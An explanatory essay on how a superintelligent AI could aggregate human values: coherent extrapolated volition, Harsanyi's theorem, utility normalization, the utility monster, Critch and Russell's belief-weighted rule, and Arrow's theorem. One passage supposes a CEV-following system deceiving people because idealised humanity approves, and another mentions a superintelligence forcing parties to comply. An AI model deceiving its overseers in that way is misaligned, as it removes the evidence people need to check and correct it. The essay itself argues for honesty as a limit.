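Yudkowsky expects people to agree more after extrapolation than they do now, because some disagreements depend on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, and others on impulses that people would rather not have. He also thinks goodwill adds up across groups in a way that hatred doesn't. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other.

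Better information could resolve some real disagreements more fully than others. *Position* cites an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. This is partly a belief about how children develop, so evidence could change it. The paper also mentions support for caste segregation in India. Someone who opposes marriage between castes may hold some false beliefs, but if they also value the separation itself, correcting those beliefs would not remove the disagreement.

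Leibo and colleagues reject the idea that moral disagreements all come from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our better selves would disown. They think societies hold together because laws, courts and customs manage conflict between people who want different things. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) develops the same view, arguing that people disagree partly because they have different interests, histories and positions in society, and that disagreement has persisted throughout history despite intellectual progress.

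The historical record is evidence against easy convergence, but it doesn't fully test CEV, because nobody has had the knowledge or time to think that the proposal assumes. CEV also allows for disagreement that doesn't come from error. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence and asking what advice they would give an atheist doing the same. Leibo and colleagues read this story as ending with both sides discovering a single extrapolated volition, but in Yudkowsky's version the two sides agree only on a procedure, and the terrorists still hope that it will lead everyone to Islam. He also says that the system might find that humanity wants nothing coherent, and that programmers must not force it to report otherwise.

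Arbital treats a total failure to find agreement as a sign that the programmers have chosen a silly definition of what people want. Most people would surely still want not to be killed by a rogue machine, even if they disagreed about minor matters such as pizza toppings. The system could then prevent those deaths and take no action on the matters people disagreed about.

Most political conflicts are less serious than extinction but harder to leave alone than disagreements about pizza. If extrapolation didn't change the utilities of groups A, B and C in the earlier example, they would still agree only on rejecting the fourth policy. Suppose instead that C learned it had underrated Q, and its utility under Q rose from 10 to 40. The conflict would narrow, since all three groups would then prefer Q to R, but A would still want P.

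Prinzing doubts that hermits and Wall Street traders, or neo-Nazis and campaigners for social justice, would agree on politics or morality even after idealisation, so he expects that a CEV system would be unable to act on many important issues. Doing nothing wouldn't be neutral. If people disagreed about whether anyone may own artificial minds, for example, a system that didn't intervene would leave the owners free to keep them.

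### Whether agreement justifies acting

Even if everyone's extrapolated wishes agreed, a proposal would still have to explain why a system may act on them against what people now say. Yudkowsky thinks a human helper shouldn't do this. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that, because people are bad at judging what others really want and too inclined to interfere with others for their own good. He thinks a powerful machine needs different precautions, because a genie that warned Fred his wish was deadly, and then granted it when he insisted, would hardly have helped him.

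The genie example is convincing because Fred already wants to stay alive. It gives much less support to acting on a wish that he would recognise only after years of education. Under Yudkowsky's original rules, such a distant wish would have had little power to impose anything on Fred, but he withdrew those rules as fixed requirements. Humanity might restore them after extrapolation, but then idealised people would be deciding how much the objections of actual people should count.

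People might also agree on something bad, even after their wishes were idealised. In another passage that Prinzing quotes, Bostrom compares moral goodness to a precious metal that may be rare in human nature, so that refining the ore might leave worthless slag or something toxic. *Position* raises the more specific worry that an idealised humanity might approve of some well-meant deception, because flattering illusions can make people happier and more persistent. A CEV system that reached this conclusion would deceive people, because CEV ranks nothing above what humanity would want. The paper proposes making honesty a limit that even extrapolated wishes can't override.

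A defender of CEV could reply that people who had thought it through might accept a few kind deceptions, and that forbidding them would impose the designers' own view of honesty. This is a fair reply if the deceptions are harmless. But anyone checking whether the system follows CEV depends on it to report accurately, so allowing even limited deception would weaken the main evidence that it was working. Designers therefore have a practical reason to require honesty from the start, whatever they think about the morality of white lies.

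### Whether the procedure is fair to those who disagree

Arbital compares choosing CEV to settling a disagreement between two scientists about the mass of an electron. One believes it is 9.1 × 10<sup>−28</sup> grams and the other 9.1 × 10<sup>−34</sup>. Neither wants to program the other's figure into an AI, and a compromise of 9.1 × 10<sup>−31</sup> would satisfy nobody. They could still agree to give the AI a good method for weighing evidence and let it work out the answer. Similarly, people with opposing values might accept CEV because each expects to do well under it, or at least can't name a fairer method.

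Yudkowsky supports this by asking what general policy people would recommend to a programmer if they couldn't mention their own names. He expects them to recommend consulting everybody. Somebody called Dennis may think it fair that he should own the world, but no one else would advise the programmer to listen to him.

The comparison with physics is limited. Both scientists want to know the true mass and would accept a result that proved them wrong, but a religious believer may not think the extrapolated wishes of eight billion people are evidence about God's will at all. To accept CEV, that believer would have to give up a claim to authority, and the most they could get in return is that everyone else gives up theirs too. This may well be a reasonable bargain, and it is easier to accept before anyone knows the result, but a group that expected to lose would have little reason to join.

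One of Yudkowsky's correspondents objected that CEV could coerce people who want only to be left alone. Yudkowsky replied that a system that started by extrapolating everyone together could later hand decisions to individuals, but one that started with individuals could never switch back. He also argued that a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, so a system that extrapolated each infant alone might turn it into a strange kind of super-infant. But a collective starting point isn't always reversible either, since a majority could vote itself permanent control.

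More recent critics have focused on who gets to choose the goals. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to help people flourish, but distinguish guidance that people have authorised from goals that somebody else defines or enforces on their behalf. They recommend many legitimate centres of oversight instead of a single institutional or moral chokepoint. CEV would rely on authorisation that people would give after extrapolation, which nobody would actually have given. But no plan could get actual consent from eight billion people, and one centre of oversight would still have to settle disputes between the others.

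### When most people's extrapolated wishes are cruel

In 2004, Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20% of humanity would care about others even after extrapolation. The other 80% might vote to let anyone with computing power do whatever they liked with it, including creating and torturing innocent sentient beings. None of the voters would suffer, so only the caring minority would object.

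Yudkowsky answered that anyone who calls humanity rotten must be comparing it with something better. That standard exists in a human mind, so extrapolation should be able to find it. This shows only that somebody holds the standard, not that most people do or would come to. He admitted that the cruel outcome was a real possibility but still refused to write a bill of rights into the system. He said that if he drew up ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He would let the programmers switch the system off but not steer it, and would allow them perhaps three attempts at a starting procedure.

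The contributors' veto mentioned earlier is part of a three-stage check that Arbital later added, for the scenario in which 90% of people would happily mistreat artificial minds:

1. The system extrapolates the wishes of everyone alive. It then extrapolates the wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by their contributions, and lets them approve or reject the result without changing it. If they approve, the system acts on it.
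2. If they reject it, the system tries again. This time it leaves out those parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everybody else's wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote on the new result.
3. If they reject that too, the system shuts down safely and the project thinks again.

The system would extrapolate people as though they were unconcerned about the check, so that they couldn't adjust their wishes to get past it. The contributors would judge only whether the first result was too horrible to allow, and the system would ignore any hope they had that the second stage might suit them better.

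Arbital defends the second stage as poetic justice. People who believe that the powerful may ignore everyone else can't consistently complain when a powerful project ignores that part of them. The argument works well against someone who would disregard all other people. But the 90% in the scenario might treat every living human fairly and mistreat only artificial minds. Whether the filter would catch them depends on whether artificial minds count among the "others" whose welfare matters, which is what the two sides disagree about. If the programmers decide that artificial minds count, they have settled the dispute themselves. If not, the cruel majority passes through the filter, and the contributors' second vote has to stop it.

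The check also depends on the contributors being kinder than everyone else. If they were equally indifferent to artificial minds, they would approve the first result. Weighting by contribution would give the largest say to whoever had done or paid the most, and funding a computer project doesn't make a person especially humane. Still, a veto that can only stop the system is much less dangerous than the power to choose the outcome, because at worst the contributors could reject a good result and leave humanity without its help.

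### Doing what is right instead

If extrapolated wishes can be cruel, a designer might prefer a system that follows morality instead. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers a system that would do whatever is morally right, using its greater intelligence to work out what that is. The designers wouldn't need to know what is right, as they would if they built in a fixed moral theory. If cruelty to artificial minds is wrong, the system wouldn't commit it, however many people approved.

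Prinzing thinks such a system would surely produce the morally best results, but he doubts that anyone could build it. People disagree about which acts are wrong, what makes them wrong, and whether there are moral facts at all. A machine would probably have to learn moral concepts from people who disagree like this, so it might inherit the confusion it was supposed to resolve. One could tell the system to shut down if it found no moral facts, but that wouldn't help if it misunderstood what it was looking for.

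A system that succeeded might also do things that nobody wanted. For example, if the correct morality requires maximising total happiness, the system might replace humanity with beings that are better at being happy, such as the super-beneficiaries described earlier.

Bostrom's compromise lets the system follow humanity's CEV as long as it does nothing morally impermissible. Morality often permits acts that aren't the best available. If it is permissible for people to keep some resources that others could use better, the system could respect that choice and still refuse to help the cruel majority. But some moral theories permit only the best act, and if one of those were true, the compromise would give people no more freedom than the original proposal. The system would also have to work out both what morality forbids and what humanity would want, which are both hard problems.

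*Position*'s floor of factual accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness is less demanding. The paper argues that accuracy and competence are already part of extrapolation, because nobody can work out what people would want if they knew more without getting the facts right. Developers can also test these two today, which they can't do with an extrapolated wish. Honesty and lawfulness help with almost any goal. Such a floor would forbid lying about the treatment of artificial minds, but it might not prevent their mistreatment if the law allowed it. The moral limit in Bostrom's compromise would cover that case, if anyone could work out how to specify it.

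### Blending views and loving everyone

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, and Joel Pitt proposed a variant called coherent blended volition in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). Yudkowsky would have a machine predict what people would come to want, whereas Goertzel and Pitt would have people work it out together with the help of software. They would look for a compact, harmonious blend that keeps the essential elements of different views but need not be an average of them. The people whose views were blended would have to agree that the result kept enough of what mattered to them.

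This gives actual people a chance to object, which CEV doesn't, but it also corrects fewer of their mistakes. If everyone in the discussion wrongly believed that the diamond was in box A, the blend of their views would contain the same mistake. Some views also can't be blended in a way that both sides could accept. A slave-owner and an abolitionist might agree to limit the number of slaves, but the abolitionist could hardly say that the essential part of their view had survived.

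Prinzing would instead instruct the system to love everyone equally, meaning it should care about each person's well-being for their own sake. The system could study many examples of loving relationships. It also wouldn't need people to agree before it helped them. If Abe wanted Bea to be destitute, the system would refuse, because it cared about Bea as much as about Abe. If a hermit and a hedge fund manager wanted to live in different societies, it could give each a separate place to live.

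This plan puts people's welfare ahead of what they want, so it risks overruling their decisions about their own lives. Prinzing expects that a loving system would avoid this, because autonomy is an important part of well-being. He also accepts that loving people equally probably means giving their interests equal weight. When only one of two people can have what they need, the system would have to judge how much each stands to lose, and loving them both doesn't provide a way to measure that.

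## Weighing interests on a common scale

When only one of two people can have something they both need, a common answer is to give it to whoever would gain more. For a system with many parties, that means adding up everybody's utilities and choosing the policy with the largest total. In the three-group example, the system would choose P, whose total is 120. But P leaves B with only 2, so somebody in B might question why the system should add utilities at all.

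### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The best-known answer comes from an economist. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that anyone who accepts three assumptions about uncertain prospects has to add:

1. Each party ranks prospects by expected utility.
2. The system also ranks prospects by the expected value of some utility function of its own.
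3. If every party thinks one prospect at least as good as another, the system agrees. If some party also thinks it strictly better, the system ranks it strictly higher.

Everyone must also use the same probabilities. The system's utility function is then a weighted sum, w<sub>A</sub>U<sub>A</sub> + w<sub>B</sub>U<sub>B</sub> + w<sub>C</sub>U<sub>C</sub>, with every weight above zero.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses fruit to explain the proof. Ann wants an apple, Bob wants a strawberry, and neither wants a coconut. In one coin toss, heads gives both the fruit they want and tails gives both a coconut. In another, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each person has a 50% chance of the fruit they want either way, so both are indifferent between the two tosses. By the third assumption,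 the system must be indifferent too.

Let V be the system's utility function, with two coconuts worth 0. The two tosses are equally good, so ½V(both happy) = ½V(only Ann happy) + ½V(only Bob happy). Doubling each side shows that making both happy is worth the sum of making each happy alone. When only Ann's fruit varies, Bob is indifferent and the system must follow Ann's preferences, so it values each outcome at her utility multiplied by a fixed number, her weight.

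People who care about equality may object to the first step, because the first toss always treats Ann and Bob alike while the second always disappoints one of them. Some philosophers therefore accept the third assumption for outcomes that are certain but reject it for gambles. Others reject the second assumption. If Ann and Bob both want the only apple, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to Ann. But a system that maximises expected utility, and rates it equally good for either to have the apple, must rate the toss no better than giving it to Ann.

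The result doesn't require the assumptions to hold perfectly. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if a system departs from unanimous preferences by at most a small amount, its utility function differs from a weighted sum by at most half that amount.

### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, as Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. Doubling B's weight makes Q the winner in the three-group example. Quadrupling C's weight makes R the winner, with 177 against 174 for P and 140 for Q. So the theorem rules out none of the three policies, but it does require a system to use the same weights for its other decisions as for choosing among P, Q and R. The system couldn't favour C when dividing water and A when dividing land unless their utilities justified the difference.

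The numbers in the sum also may not measure anything that matters morally. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) recount the economist Amartya Sen's criticism that Harsanyi's theorems are hardly relevant to social ethics. The utilities describe how people choose between gambles and may not measure well-being. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, their total utility is about 3.2. The system would prefer the equal division, although total well-being is the same in both cases.

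Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that the theorem alone doesn't establish utilitarianism, which would add up well-being itself. But they still think the theorem is important, because it ties the system's attitude to inequality to people's attitudes to risk. A utility function shaped like a square root describes someone who is cautious with their own well-being, and adding such utilities gives priority to the worse off. This is a strange basis for deciding how much somebody's poverty matters, since a person who enjoys gambling doesn't suffer less from hunger as a result.

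### Favouring the worst-off group

A designer worried about B could use a rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that chooses the policy whose worst-off group does best. The lowest numbers are 2 under P, 10 under Q and 12 under R, so the rule chooses R. But moving from Q to R raises the minimum by only 2, while A and B together lose 63. The worst-off group also changes, from C under Q to A under R.

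In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) explains that adding requires comparing people's gains and losses, while the worst-off rule requires comparing how well off they are. Suppose the designers had set C's zero point 50 units too high, and corrected it by adding 50 to each of C's numbers. All the totals would rise by 50, so P would still have the largest. But the lowest numbers for P, Q and R would become 2, 40 and 12, so the worst-off rule would select Q instead of R.

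Rawls's later work avoids some of this difficulty by identifying the worst off as those with the smallest share of "primary goods", such as rights and income. A system can measure income more easily than utility. But two people with the same income can have very different needs, for example if one of them must pay for constant medical care.

### Why utilities have no common unit

The three-group example assumed that the groups' numbers were already on a common scale, but the usual way of measuring utility doesn't provide one. To place half a cake on Alice's scale, a designer could assign 0 to no cake and 30 to a whole one, then ask for the lowest chance of a whole cake she would accept in exchange for half. If she answers two-thirds, half a cake gets 20. Assigning 3,000 to a whole cake and 2,000 to half would describe the same preferences.

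The choice of scale makes no difference until the system adds A's utility to somebody else's. If the designers halve all of A's numbers, A still wants the same things just as much. But the totals become 70 for P, 90 for Q and 66 for R, so Q wins instead of P.

People compare each other's gains in ordinary life. Harsanyi imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and asking which of his friends would enjoy it most. He thinks such judgements can be mistaken without being meaningless. He argues that people's tastes depend on their genes, education and experience, through psychological laws that are the same for everyone, so someone who knew those laws could work out how much each person would enjoy the concert. He concedes that some comparisons may be impossible. For example, we might be unable to tell whether admirers of a very obscure kind of abstract art are enjoying it greatly or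 deceiving themselves.

If Harsanyi is right, a superintelligence should be better than any human at comparing different people's gains, because it could understand people's psychology better. If there is no fact about whose gain is larger, extra intelligence wouldn't help, and the designers would have to choose a common unit themselves.

Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends comparisons between people by proposing a common unit, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that if these increases count equally for everyone, a more sensitive person gains more from the same rise in income. That may sometimes be true, but it would also give a wine connoisseur a claim to better wine than someone who can't tell two bottles apart.

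### Giving each party an equal say

Another approach is to choose units that give the parties equal influence. The simplest version sets each party's worst option at 0 and its best at 1. For group A, R becomes 0 and P becomes 1. Q, which is 28 units above R on a range of 88, becomes 0.32. After the designers do the same for B and C, R has the largest total.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prefer to equalise variance, which measures how widely numbers spread around their average. In the three-group example, this means dividing each group's utilities by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which is about 36.7 for A, 23.8 for B and 10.4 for C. In the last column below, each group's average is also set to zero, which doesn't affect the ranking.

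| Policy | Plain total | Lowest group | Total on 0-to-1 scales | Total with equal variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 120 | 2 | 1.32 | −0.08 |
| Q | 110 | 10 | 1.32 | −0.05 |
| R | 72 | 12 | 1.40 | 0.12 |

R wins on both adjusted scales because C's numbers originally covered a much smaller range than A's. The adjustment treats C's gain of 25 from its worst policy to its best as equal to A's gain of 88.

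The two methods differ more when parties have differently shaped preferences. Suppose there are 100 options. One party scores half of them 0 and the other half 1, while another scores one option 0, another 1 and the remaining 98 at 0.5. The standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.07. Dividing each party's scores by its standard deviation gives the first party a range of 2 and the second a range of about 14. On 0-to-1 scales their ranges would be equal, and the first party would dominate most decisions because it rates every option at one extreme or the other.

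Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with moral theories, because weighing them raises the same mathematical problem as weighing people's interests. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If both theories are put on 0-to-1 scales, the lie is as bad under the second theory as the ten billion lives of agony are under the first, so on this scaling she shouldn't lie.

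They give two arguments for equalising variance. First, a party that is indifferent between all options has no influence, so one can measure a party's influence by how far its utilities are from complete indifference. On the usual geometric measure of distance, equal distance means equal variance. Second, they show that under this method, a tiny increase in any party's weight improves the expected result by the same amount from that party's point of view. They present their conclusion as tentative and acknowledge that a different measure of distance would support 0-to-1 scales.

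Both methods have a further problem if the designers consider only the options currently available, because including an inferior option can change the ranking. Suppose the fourth policy from the earlier example, which gave A 30 and B 50, gave C nothing instead of 8. All three groups would still prefer Q to it, but including it stretches C's range. On 0-to-1 scales the totals become 1.51 for P, 1.60 for Q and 1.40 for R, so Q wins and R comes last. Equalising variance also makes Q the winner. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, give a similar example and warn that anyone who can alter how a party rates an irrelevant option can manipulate the ranking.

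Peitler and Schlag reply that unavailable options can provide essential information. In an example they discuss, four kindergarten children would each get 1,001 toys under one plan and 1,000 under another. A fifth child would die under the first plan and be cured under the second. With only these two options on everyone's 0-to-1 scale, the first plan wins by 4 to 1. If the scales also include plans under which each of the other four children would die, one extra toy becomes a tiny fraction of each child's range, and the second plan wins.

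Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would likewise set the scales using all the decisions that might arise. This avoids another fault of scales based only on the available options. With two policies available at a time, 0-to-1 scaling would choose P over Q, Q over R and R over P. But somebody would have to decide which possible decisions to include, and for a superintelligence the list might contain futures far better or worse than anything people have experienced. If one party could imagine an eternal paradise and another cared only about ordinary life, 0-to-1 scaling would give the first party's everyday interests very little weight.

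Parties could also gain by lying. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post on related work, notes that no method of this kind is immune to lying unless it makes one party a dictator. With the original three policies on 0-to-1 scales, A gets its worst policy, R. If A claimed that Q was worth 56 to it instead of 40, Q's total would rise to 1.50 and Q would win, so A would get 40 instead of 12. A system that could read people's preferences directly would be harder to fool, though people might then try to change their preferences.

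### The utility monster

Robert Nozick's utility monster is the classic objection to adding up well-being. Suppose a monster and 100 people share 101 tonnes of food. Each person gains one unit of well-being per tonne and the monster gains 1,000. Equal shares would produce 1,100 units, but giving the monster everything would produce 101,000, so a system that maximised total well-being would let the people starve. Digital minds might actually gain far more well-being from resources than people do. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) raises a related worry, that adding favours small groups with very strong opinions.

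Other rules divide the food very differently:

| The system maximises | Monster's food | Each person's food |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total well-being | 101 tonnes | None |
| Total of the square roots of well-being | 91.8 tonnes | 92 kg |
| Well-being of the worst off | 1 kg | 1,010 kg |

Giving some priority to the worse off keeps the people alive but still leaves the monster with about 91% of the food. The worst-off rule handles the monster much better but has trouble with the opposite case. If the monster gained only a thousandth as much from food as each person did, the rule would give it 91.8 tonnes and leave each person with 92 kg.

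Some defenders of adding up utilities accept the monster's claim. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, another forum post, argues that people's intuitions about dividing goods are unreliable guides to dividing utility. We are used to extra food mattering less to those who already have plenty, but a utility function already accounts for that, so the monster does gain 1,000 units from its last tonne.

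The post also argues that any alternative to a weighted sum can make choices that are worse for everyone. Suppose a system can give Ann and Bob 4 units each, or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 10 and which gets nothing. Both prefer the coin toss, which gives each of them 5 on average, but a system that considered only how the worst-off person would fare after the toss would give them 4 each.

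This is a real drawback of the worst-off rule, but it is small in this case. Ann and Bob each lose one unit on average, whereas adding up well-being in the monster's case results in 100 deaths. Anyone choosing between the rules needs to know how often each kind of case would arise and how much harm it would do.

Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't require the system to feed the monster, because it doesn't require equal weights. If the monster's weight were a thousandth of a person's, a tonne of food would add the same amount to the total whoever ate it. Scoring everybody from 0 for no food to 1 for all of it would have the same effect. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention that one might damp the monster's preferences like this for fairness, even if they really were stronger than anyone else's.

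But damping can't distinguish a utility monster from somebody in desperate need. A burn victim might gain a thousand times more from a dose of morphine than a person with a mild headache. A system that gave them equal ranges so that neither had more influence would ignore the reason to give the burn victim the morphine. Designers could limit how much any party takes from the others overall and still compare urgent needs directly, but they would have to decide which needs were urgent.

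### Parties who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties agree on how likely everything is. Real parties rarely do. Critch and Russell show that when parties disagree, adding their utilities with fixed weights can leave everyone dissatisfied.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each assigns a utility of 30 to the whole cake, 20 to half and 0 to none, and neither cares about its colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If they tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet on the colour, to an even split, which gives each of them 20.

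A robot that added their utilities with fixed weights couldn't carry out this plan. If each person had between a third and two-thirds of the total weight, it would split the cake whatever its colour. If either had more than two-thirds, it would always give that person the whole cake. If one had exactly two-thirds, the robot could either split the cake or give that person all of it, but that still wouldn't give both of them 27.

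Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal system must evaluate actions for each principal using that principal's own beliefs, updated on what the system has observed, and must change the principals' weights as it learns. If principal j starts with weight w<sub>j</sub>, and the system's observations o had probability P<sub>j</sub>(o) under j's initial beliefs, the weight becomes w<sub>j</sub> × P<sub>j</sub>(o). The system then chooses the action a that maximises the sum of w<sub>j</sub> × P<sub>j</sub>(o) × E<sub>j</sub>(a) over all principals, where E<sub>j</sub>(a) is the utility that j would expect from a.

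Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of ½ and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's weight becomes ½ × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes ½ × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5. Splitting it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5, so Alice gets the cake, as they agreed.

The proof treats the initial weights as probabilities. The system behaves as though a hidden coin had decided whether it is in a world that works as Alice believes or one that works as Bob believes. In each world, only that person's utility counts. Seeing a red cake is evidence that the system is in Alice's world. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, no observation could favour either world, so their weights would stay fixed and the rule would reduce to Harsanyi's.

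The theorem assumes that each principal knows what the others believe when they create the system, and still disagrees with them. This condition is hard to meet. If Alice learned that Bob was 90% sure of green, she would have reason to ask what he had seen. If he had visited the bakery, she should change her mind, and the bet would lose its appeal. Critch and Russell accept that principals should reconsider like this, and apply the theorem only to disagreements that remain afterwards.

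The prospect of a bet may discourage such conversations. If Bob had been to the bakery and seen a green cake, he would do better to keep quiet, because Alice's mistake would win him the whole cake. Critch and Russell suggest that future systems might increase principals' weights to reward them for sharing information. The reward would need to be worth more than what Bob expected to gain by keeping quiet.

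### When people agree for opposite reasons

Alice's and Bob's expected utilities from the bet add up to 54, but no division of the cake gives them more than 40 in total. An even split gives them 20 each, while the bet gives one of them 30 and the other nothing, whatever colour the cake is. An observer who thought the two colours equally likely would expect the bet to give each of them 15, less than the 20 they turned down. Both prefer the bet only because they hold opposite beliefs about the colour.

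Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that this kind of agreement carries no moral weight. He imagines a small, poor country considering a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and ideas to end a way of life they consider backward. The others treasure that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience and change nothing important. Everyone favours the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about what it will do. Mongin thinks an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build it.

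He doesn't conclude that the organisation must refuse, because people's agreement doesn't settle the question either way when their reasons conflict. His argument doesn't depend on anyone being irrational, since reasonable people can hold different beliefs and want different things.

Mongin also considers counting agreement only when people share the relevant beliefs as well as the preferences. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler show that with a suitable restriction of this kind, a group can average its members' utilities and, separately, their beliefs. A robot that followed this method with equal weights would treat the cake as equally likely to be red or green, and would split it.

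But shared beliefs can also mislead. If two people each secretly draw a white ball from an urn of mostly black ones, each will think the other probably drew black, so both will believe that the colours differ. Anyone who saw both balls would know that they match. Mongin uses an urn example of this kind to argue that an observer needn't adopt a belief just because everybody holds it. A system that averaged people's conclusions without considering their evidence would make the same mistake with high confidence.

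*Spurious unanimity revisited* (2026) argues that preferences might provide enough information after all, if the system looks beyond the two options it is comparing. For instance, the robot could offer Alice and Bob other bets on the cake's colour. Their answers would reveal that they disagreed about the facts, and the robot could then decide how much weight to give their agreement.

There is still a practical argument for honouring the bet. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two nations deciding whether to share one powerful AI system or build rival ones. If each expects to do better from a bet than from a fixed division, refusing the bet might drive them into an arms race. The fixed division would have produced a larger total if they had accepted it, but that would be a poor defence of it if they had entered an arms race instead.

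### Whether better predictions should bring more power

Small differences in accuracy can have large effects under Critch and Russell's rule. Suppose ten independent events occur, and Alice gave each a probability of 60% while Bob gave each 40%. After the first event, her weight is 1.5 times his. After all ten, it is about 58 times his, which gives her 98% of the total. If Bob gave something a probability of zero and it happened, his weight would fall to zero and never recover.

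Alice and Bob might reasonably accept this for cake, but it is much harder to accept when the weights determine how far a superintelligence protects people. Being right about interest rates or the weather doesn't give anyone a stronger claim to food or freedom. The bets would tend to be won by the governments and companies with the best information, which are already the most powerful parties. A child has no forecasts to compare with theirs, so someone else would have to supply them, and the child would be less protected if that person made mistakes.

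Despite the shift in power, the system would still judge Bob's interests by his own way of interpreting evidence, however badly that had performed. If Bob distrusted medical trials and thought a useful vaccine was dangerous, the system might withhold it from him while also giving his interests less weight. CEV, by contrast, would try to work out what he would want if he understood the evidence.

Principals who lose their bets might also refuse to keep the agreement. Critch and Russell say the agreement would help negotiations only if the principals remained willing to uphold it after the system settled their bets. A superintelligence might be able to force them to comply, but knowing this beforehand would give people more reason to worry about signing.

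A designer could let parties bet part of their influence and guarantee them the rest. Parties that felt sure of their forecasts would see the guarantee as a disadvantage because it would limit what they could win, so the arrangement wouldn't be Pareto-optimal by their own estimates. But a party that admitted it might be wrong about the world, including about how good its forecasts were, would have a reason to want the guarantee.

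## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Adding utilities requires a common scale, and equalising the parties' scales can let an inferior option change the result. A designer who distrusts both methods could ask each party only to rank the options, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for combining rankings meets five conditions that each look modest. Others have since proved similar results about lying, personal liberty, and choices that affect who will exist.

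### Arrow's theorem

In the three-group example, A ranks the policies P, Q, R, B ranks them Q, R, P, and C ranks them R, P, Q. Suppose the system compares two policies at a time and follows the majority. A and C prefer P to Q, A and B prefer Q to R, and B and C prefer R to P. These majorities form a cycle, so whichever policy the system chooses, two of the three groups prefer the same alternative.

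The system could hold two votes in a fixed order and then stop, but the order would determine the result. If P faces Q and the winner faces R, R wins. If the first vote is Q against R, P wins, and if it is R against P, Q wins.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Arrow asked whether any other procedure could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions, which are roughly as follows:

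1. The procedure works whatever rankings the parties have.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If every party prefers one option to another, the procedure ranks it higher.
4. No party is a dictator, whose preferences prevail whatever everyone else wants.
5. The order of any two options depends only on how the parties rank those two. This is the independence condition.

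With three or more options, no procedure meets all five.

The three-group example contains the main idea of a standard proof. Suppose the system always follows A and B when they agree. Both prefer Q to R, so it must rank Q above R. If it also ranks P above R, A has prevailed over B and C, who both prefer R to P. If it doesn't, P must rank below Q, and B has prevailed over A and C, who both prefer P to Q. By the independence condition, the group that prevailed would still do so on those two policies however anyone's view of the third changed.

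A party that always wins one such contest against everyone else wins all of them. Suppose the system always puts P above R when A prefers P, even if everyone else disagrees. If A ranks the policies P, R, Q from best to worst and everyone else puts R first, the system must put P above R because A prevails, and R above Q because everyone agrees. It must therefore put P above Q, even if everyone except A prefers Q to P. Repeating this step for other pairs shows that A is a dictator. With more parties, the argument starts with the whole group, which must prevail when unanimous, and narrows it to smaller groups that still prevail until one party is left.

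### Ways around Arrow's theorem

Rankings leave out a lot of information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a policy takes money from Peter and gives it to Paul. Paul favours the policy and Peter opposes it, whether Paul needs the money for food or wants it for another Bugatti. A procedure that used only their rankings could not distinguish the two cases.

Measuring how strongly Paul wants the money doesn't help unless the system can compare his gain with Peter's loss. Hall and colleagues explain that if each party's utilities have their own arbitrary unit, only dictatorial rules meet the conditions. A weighted sum avoids this result by comparing gains between parties. The 0-to-1 scales in the previous section avoid it by breaking the independence condition, which is why C's rating of an inferior fourth policy could decide whether Q or R won. A rule that departs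 less from independence multiplies together the parties' improvements on one fixed benchmark, such as receiving no service at all, but someone must choose that benchmark.

A system could also choose by lottery. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) links some current AI training methods to an older voting rule, Peter Fishburn's "maximal lotteries". This rule sets the probabilities so that no alternative would, on average, win more majority votes against the drawn option than it lost. In the three-group example, each policy gets a one-third chance. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because the rule produces probabilities instead of a ranking.

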